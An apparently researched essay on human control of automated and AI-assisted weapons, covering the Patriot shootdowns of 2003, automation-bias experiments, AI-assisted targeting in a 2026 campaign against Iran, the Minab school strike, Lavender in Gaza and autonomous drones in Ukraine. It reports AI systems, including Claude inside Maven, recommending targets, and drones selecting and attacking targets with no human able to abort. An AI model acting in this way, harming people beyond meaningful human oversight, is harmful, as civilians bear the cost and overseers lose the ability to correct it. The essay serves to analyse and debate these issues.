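During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and killed three people. These were two of only 11 engagements in which Patriot units fired during that war. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, wrote the fullest account of the causes.

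*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the air is more crowded and the computer is more likely to misidentify objects. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. The Army was very pleased with the system after the war. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about reliance on automation in air defence, but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

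On 22 March 2003, a Patriot computer classified the Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait, as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. To the battery's crew, it appeared to be attacking them. The Tornado's identification equipment should have marked it as friendly, which might have corrected the mistake, but FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the equipment had probably lost power without the aircrew knowing. Information from other units might also have corrected it, but the battery was operating alone without its communications suite.

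The crew had about a minute to decide. They followed their rules for self-defence and fired, as the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament. The missile hit the aircraft about 16 miles from the battery.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence summary, the British board of inquiry found that contributory factors included the computer's criteria for classifying missiles, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine, crew training and the battery's isolation. The US Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

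Commanders then tried to get a second look at each target by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries under the director's command were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F-18.

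The two cases support the critics in different ways. The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification, which is an error of commission, but they had so little to check it against that automation bias explains only part of the error. The F-18's destruction began when the director gave an order that had an unintended effect, because the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. This was a loss of situation awareness about one's own weapon, and the safeguard that commanders had just added did not prevent it.

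Some of the weaknesses were already known. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports on an Army briefing, which acknowledged that Patriot had identified too few aircraft in earlier exercises and urged crews to operate it manually. In 2005 a Defense Science Board task force, quoted in MIT Technology Review, described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and noted that operators had learned to trust the software. The task force thought the design suited heavy missile attacks. According to SpaceNews, it still wanted operators to play a larger part in choosing targets.

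Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. American air-defence systems had long been required to operate under "positive human control", a standard nobody had clearly defined. In Hawley's experience, developers and users thought that little more than "a warm body" at the console was enough to meet it. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, but by 2017 it had not lengthened their training much, and similar incidents still occurred in operational tests.

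### Experiments on reliance

Shootdowns are rare and have many causes, so researchers have also studied reliance in experiments. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which was randomly right or wrong, from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that people with a little knowledge of AI defer to it more than people with none. These percentages are not error rates, because switching was sometimes correct.

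Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much more deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In a simulated drone mission, 135 people took part in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had said that it could be wrong, and its opinions were random.

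When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the first and from 65% to 41% in the second. The losses are large, but participants could not look at the symbol again and never learned whether an answer had been right. It was reasonable for someone who was unsure to defer to the robot if they assumed it had a better memory. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what people do when they cannot check a machine than of people refusing to check one. The researchers acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

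Two recent studies used military participants, and both complicate the critics' case. In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. They analysed the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer from the picture. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to follow it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public group. The cadets were also influenced more by how thoroughly the adviser had been tested than by whether it was a machine.

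The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that undue distrust was far more common than undue trust. The 45% figure looks too high because the cadet trials used to calculate it seem to include rounds in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The calculation uses 516 cadet trials, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

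The second study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human analysts than when it came from software. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky objects, with some justification, that legal scholars have repeated the rubber-stamp theory so often that it may become conventional wisdom without evidence.

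These findings undermine the claim that soldiers will defer to a machine because it is a machine, but they do not establish that soldiers can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Willingness to approve, like an approval rate, does not measure accuracy, and a sceptical officer who turns down more strikes may still turn down the wrong ones. None of these experiments measured errors of omission either. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this about their own design, in which participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

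### Trained crews and better screens

Defenders of human approval can fairly object that most evidence of automation bias comes from people with no stake in the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for unfamiliar tasks such as predicting reoffending. All four that found no bias had used experts on tasks from their own field. Three other studies of experts working in their own field did find bias, but the evidence was much weaker. The online workers' error rates should therefore not be applied to soldiers. However, the Patriot crews were also trained professionals, and their training had taught them to trust the system.

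The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An interface that lets users approve with one click but requires a written reason for a rejection would thus favour approval.

The Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot can both fire automatically at incoming missiles. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 paper by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, argues that differences in the two services' doctrine and training affected how far crews relied on the automation. Navy practice kept people more firmly in charge, while the Army's encouraged them to trust the machine. This suggests that automation bias can be reduced, but ships and land batteries work in different conditions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

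Aegis crews have also made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct information from the system. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Crews have to learn when to doubt the machine, since training them simply to doubt it would not have prevented this error. Hawley thought they could learn this only through long practice on hard cases, which routine Army postings cut short. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, add that training, procedures and design meant to solve a problem can make it worse. The standby order that preceded the loss of the F-18 may be an example.

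People also kill by mistake when no software is involved. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy. Ramos gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between sources might have changed the outcome, but still wants a human to make the decision. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that a mass missile attack calls for a high degree of automation. Both positions are compatible with the critics' argument. Using a machine may be justified if it makes fewer mistakes than a person, but the justification is then the machine's record, not the approval of someone who could not have corrected it.

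### Who takes the blame

Approval also affects who is held responsible for a mistake. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish wrote that the operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, when a complex system fails, the nearest human absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

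After the F-18 was lost, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, with a system their commanders had told them to trust. The director had some part in the loss, since the director's order set off the launch. But the board proposed to punish the person who misunderstood the automatic mode, when other people had decided to use that mode, shortened the training and ignored a warning written 11 years earlier.

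## Tempo and the time left for human decisions

Tempo is the pace at which events and recommendations arrive compared with the time people need to assess them. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to judge one aircraft. The staff who pick targets for an air campaign may have weeks to study a building and still fall behind, because they have thousands of buildings to study. These problems need different remedies. A headquarters with too many recommendations can add reviewers, but adding reviewers does not give a crew more time before an incoming missile arrives.

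### How control changes with time

Erik Hollnagel, who helped found cognitive systems engineering, described in 1993 how people's control of a task changes with circumstances. His contextual control model has four modes. In strategic control, people look well ahead and weigh several goals. In tactical control, they follow a known procedure and plan about as far ahead as it covers. In opportunistic control, they respond to whatever stands out at the moment. In scrambled control, they act almost at random, as people do in a panic. The mode depends largely on how much time people think they have, but also on how many goals they are pursuing and whether they have a plan ready.

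Hollnagel and David Woods later separated the time people need to work out what is happening, to choose a response and to carry it out. People lose control if these steps together take longer than the situation allows. Suppose a missile-defence crew has 60 seconds. If it needs 40 to make sense of an odd track, 15 to choose a response and 10 to act, it finishes five seconds too late.

Such a crew can work strategically before its shift, when it decides which routes friendly aircraft will use and when automatic fire would be justified. When one track appears, the operator can work tactically by checking the identification signal and calling a neighbouring unit. With ten tracks, the operator may attend to whichever symbol is flashing. In the scrambled mode, the operator presses buttons without a plan.

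A targeting staff is less likely to panic, but it may slide from tactical to opportunistic control, where analysts stop working through a checklist and instead open the files the software ranked highest. Every file still gets an approval, so an outsider would struggle to notice the change.

The model does not give a time in seconds for each mode, and a practised crew can stay in tactical control when novices could not. An article in The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner country's AI, with 30 of those seconds given to the legal officer. The commander has no procedure and makes one up. The article proposes a script of five questions for the legal officer, starting with whether the evidence identifies a lawful target without the AI. Rehearsing the script should help the commander stay in tactical control. But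 five questions in 30 seconds leave six seconds each, so someone must have worked out most of the answers beforehand.

### A thousand attacks in a day

The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. NOTUS reported that Anthropic's language model Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Reviewers can work in parallel, so this rate alone doesn't show that the attacks came too fast for people to check.

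| Time per review | Total work for 1,000 attacks | Reviewers working without pause for 24 hours | People on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | Fewer than 1 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 7 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 42 | 125 |

A large headquarters could find 125 people. Or five people working eight-hour days could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets in the month before a war. The rate of attack therefore doesn't prove that review was either cursory or careful. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many qualified reviewers there were, how much they had prepared, what evidence they opened and how recent it was.

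Little information is public about the time left for human decisions. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the Washington Post, reports that planners added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, and that some of the intelligence on targets was several years old. Bloomberg found that software had cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Neither report establishes how long people spent checking each target.

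The software was the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining surveillance and other intelligence. Accounts of Claude's role differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The two figures of 1,000 may count different things, because a suggested target is not the same as an attack. Used this way, Maven is decision-support software and falls outside Directive 3000.09.

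Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for the claim by Maven's supporters that it makes targeting more accurate. The rise in deaths does not by itself show that Maven caused it, since the number of strikes and the rules for them can also change.

On 16 September 2026, witnesses testified to Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether people can keep up also depends on how many of them a military assigns to the job, as the table shows.

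### The strike on the Minab girls' school

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, reports at least 157 deaths, most of them children. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times.

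Reporters have described three possible causes, which are easy to run together: outdated data, a machine's recommendation and poor human review.

The evidence is strongest for outdated data, which several news organisations have reported from their own sources. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), summarised American reporting on the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Bloomberg's sources said that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility.

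The same sources said Maven then recommended the site for attack on the first day. If so, the software may have passed on an old human error rather than making a new one. An analyst who looked only at the records would have made the same mistake.

Officials told American reporters that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. In terms of function allocation, nobody seems to have clearly assigned the job of checking the records' age. Yet CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them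 for "expediency". Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser, told The Intercept (2026) that an image and initial intelligence are "just the start" of a targeter's work.

No published official inquiry has confirmed any of the three causes. The accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry come from unnamed officials. In July, Pentagon leaders had still not ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October and does not appear to have done so since. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles and that there were reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, but these findings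 do not establish how the school came to be on the list.

If the reports are right, analysts had spotted the change seven years before 28 February, so a lack of time that day does not explain why the school was missed. Haste may still have mattered in the weeks before, when officials reportedly passed over the warnings. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These changes could catch outdated records, provided staff know which checks the software performs and which they must still do themselves.

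### Twenty-second checks in Gaza

The best-known claim about cursory review concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the military relied heavily on target lists drawn up with AI. Officers reportedly approved Lavender's recommendations after about 20 seconds and treated them as equivalent to human analysis. The Israeli military denies this. In statements quoted by The Cove, it called the report's figures "baseless in fact" and acknowledged that Lavender exists, but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it".

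One of the disputed figures is the length of the target list, 37,000. At 20 seconds per target, one officer could have checked them all in about 26 eight-hour days, and thirty officers could have given each target ten minutes in the same period. If the checks really were that short, the length of the list did not make them necessary. Some targets may have been open to attack only briefly, but officers could have examined the case against a person beforehand. A thorough review takes longer than 20 seconds, though that might be enough time to confirm that nothing has changed since the review.

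### Control before the moment of firing

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, argued in 2019 that the debate focuses too much on the final decision to fire. Militaries spread control across a targeting process. Commanders set objectives, analysts develop and validate targets, and specialists choose weapons and estimate the harm to civilians. Planners then assign forces, a crew carries out the attack, and others assess the result. A pilot who drops a guided bomb through cloud may never see the target, but people made the important decisions earlier in the process.

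This describes much of modern air warfare accurately, but an early mistake can also go uncorrected through a long process. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article in Technology and Society by Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes how an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three journalists. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review failed to catch the error. Each later stage is a safeguard only if the people there check the earlier work instead of relying on it.

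A weapon that picks its own target after launch is a harder case for Ekelhof's account. The best-documented recent example is a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, described in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station. Once close, it chose its own exact target, most likely propane tanks, but hit a wall on the way and exploded. Ukrainian investigators found no antennas on the drones, but they found a small Nvidia computer containing images of the terrain and code showing which objects the software had learned to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it made the computer.

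The investigators belong to one side in the war, but the physical evidence makes their account fairly strong. The evidence does not show that the software mistook a person for a target, since the drone crashed before reaching the tanks. People chose to send an explosive drone to a gas station in a city, and Ekelhof's approach helps identify them. But their control ended at launch, so nobody could call the drone off when people appeared near it.

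#### Limits on target, area and duration

The International Committee of the Red Cross and others have proposed limiting the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack, the area it may search and how long it may operate. The Zaporizhzhia drone would come close to meeting all three limits, with one kind of target, one gas station and a single short approach. The Red Cross also wants to confine such weapons to places without civilians, which would have ruled out this attack because there were people nearby.

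Limiting only the area gives people much weaker control. In a 2024 test that became public in June 2026, Ukraine reportedly sent ten autonomous quadcopters to a stretch of front near Bakhmut. "Everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead", the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted by Wilkins in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*. Such an instruction makes no exception for a medic or a surrendering soldier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), the Ukrainians then sent piloted drones to find out what the quadcopters had hit, and concluded that the quadcopters had killed two soldiers and destroyed a truck. The account rests largely on Kokhanovskyy, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated it as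 unconfirmed in August.

#### Different rules for different weapons

In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single standard of human control for all weapons. They also reject the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, in which humans exercise control during planning, because it gives a weapon too much freedom to engage targets that emerge later. Their rules adapt the roboticist Noel Sharkey's five levels of human control. The two levels with the most control are the default, and states would have to agree on exceptions.

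| Level | What the human does | When it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | Chooses among targets that software suggests | By default |
| L3 | Approves a target that software has selected | Targets planned in advance; attacks on people in structured settings without civilians |
| L4 | Supervises and can abort | Purely defensive systems, such as Israel's Iron Dome |
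| L5 | Defines the mission, then has no further part | No exception proposed |

The Zaporizhzhia drone operated at L5 on an attack in a city, so it clearly fails. Calling the gas station a planned target would not change this, because L3 requires someone to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Features that make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict, such as learned decision-making, loitering and swarming, also push the weapon back towards L1 and L2.

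The rules have a military drawback. A person can approve a drone's target only over a working link, and both armies in Ukraine jam links and hunt drone pilots. In practice the rules would ban offensive drones of this kind wherever operators expect to lose contact. Amoroso and Tamburrini would presumably accept that, since they hold that only a moral agent should decide to take a life, but armies that depend on such drones may not.

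A different weakness, seen at Minab, is that a rule about the final approval cannot correct a plan based on old records. At L3, the operator checks for changes since the planning stage, but the school had changed years before the war.

#### Certification

Cummings proposed replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", which has two layers. First, a senior decision maker certifies that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Second, the designers must prove that the weapon identifies targets, responds to unexpected events and respects the rules of engagement better than humans would in similar circumstances. Cummings also wants to end American arms makers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

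In Cummings's view, a Tomahawk cruise missile already passes the second test against fixed, well-mapped targets. Minab shows why both tests are necessary. A missile can fly exactly where its planners send it and still destroy a school if whoever certified the target relied on an old label. The Zaporizhzhia drone would probably fail both tests, since a working gas station is ordinarily a civilian object and no one has produced evidence that the experimental guidance outperformed a human pilot.

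A future drone might pass a fair test, and Cummings thought that militaries would then be obliged to use it, although in 2019 computer vision was too unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. Vision software has improved greatly since, but the testing problem remains because nobody can list in advance everything a drone may encounter in a city. Even if a drone passed, its record would justify using it, rather than anyone's control over a particular attack.

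### When speed is a military necessity

The argument for speed is strongest in defence. If 30 missiles arrive within two minutes, a lone supervisor has four seconds for each. Cummings notes that even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and react, not counting time to think. A crew that insisted on approving every shot would let missiles through and might die. This is why the US directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review, and why Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept supervision with a veto.

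Humans can also make bad decisions at the last moment. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq misidentified two US Army helicopters as Iraqi and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. According to Cummings, one investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. People under time pressure tend not to weigh all the relevant information, so a rule that only reserves the final decision for a human may not save lives.

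The argument is much weaker for buildings. The United States and Israel struck first on 28 February, so their planners chose the date. Surprise may have required many attacks at once, but buildings do not move, so staff could have rechecked the target list the day before.

Moving the human decision earlier is also risky because the facts may change after activation. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that when a weapon circles an area looking for targets, the conditions that justified activating it may no longer hold when it attacks, yet the state still owes civilians the same care. Deciding earlier also weakens accountability. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that once a drone loses contact, only what people did before launch can count towards liability, and a commander who could not have foreseen a death is unlikely to face prosecution.

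Even for a defensive battery, firing automatically at everything on a certain path may be right only until a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder takes that path. The crew can reduce the danger by keeping friendly aircraft out of the area and using automatic mode only during a salvo. Endsley's flexible autonomy would allow this switching between automatic and human control. An attack drone without a radio link cannot return control to its operators, so they have to judge before launch how long their information will stay accurate. On a city street, that may be less than the length of the flight.
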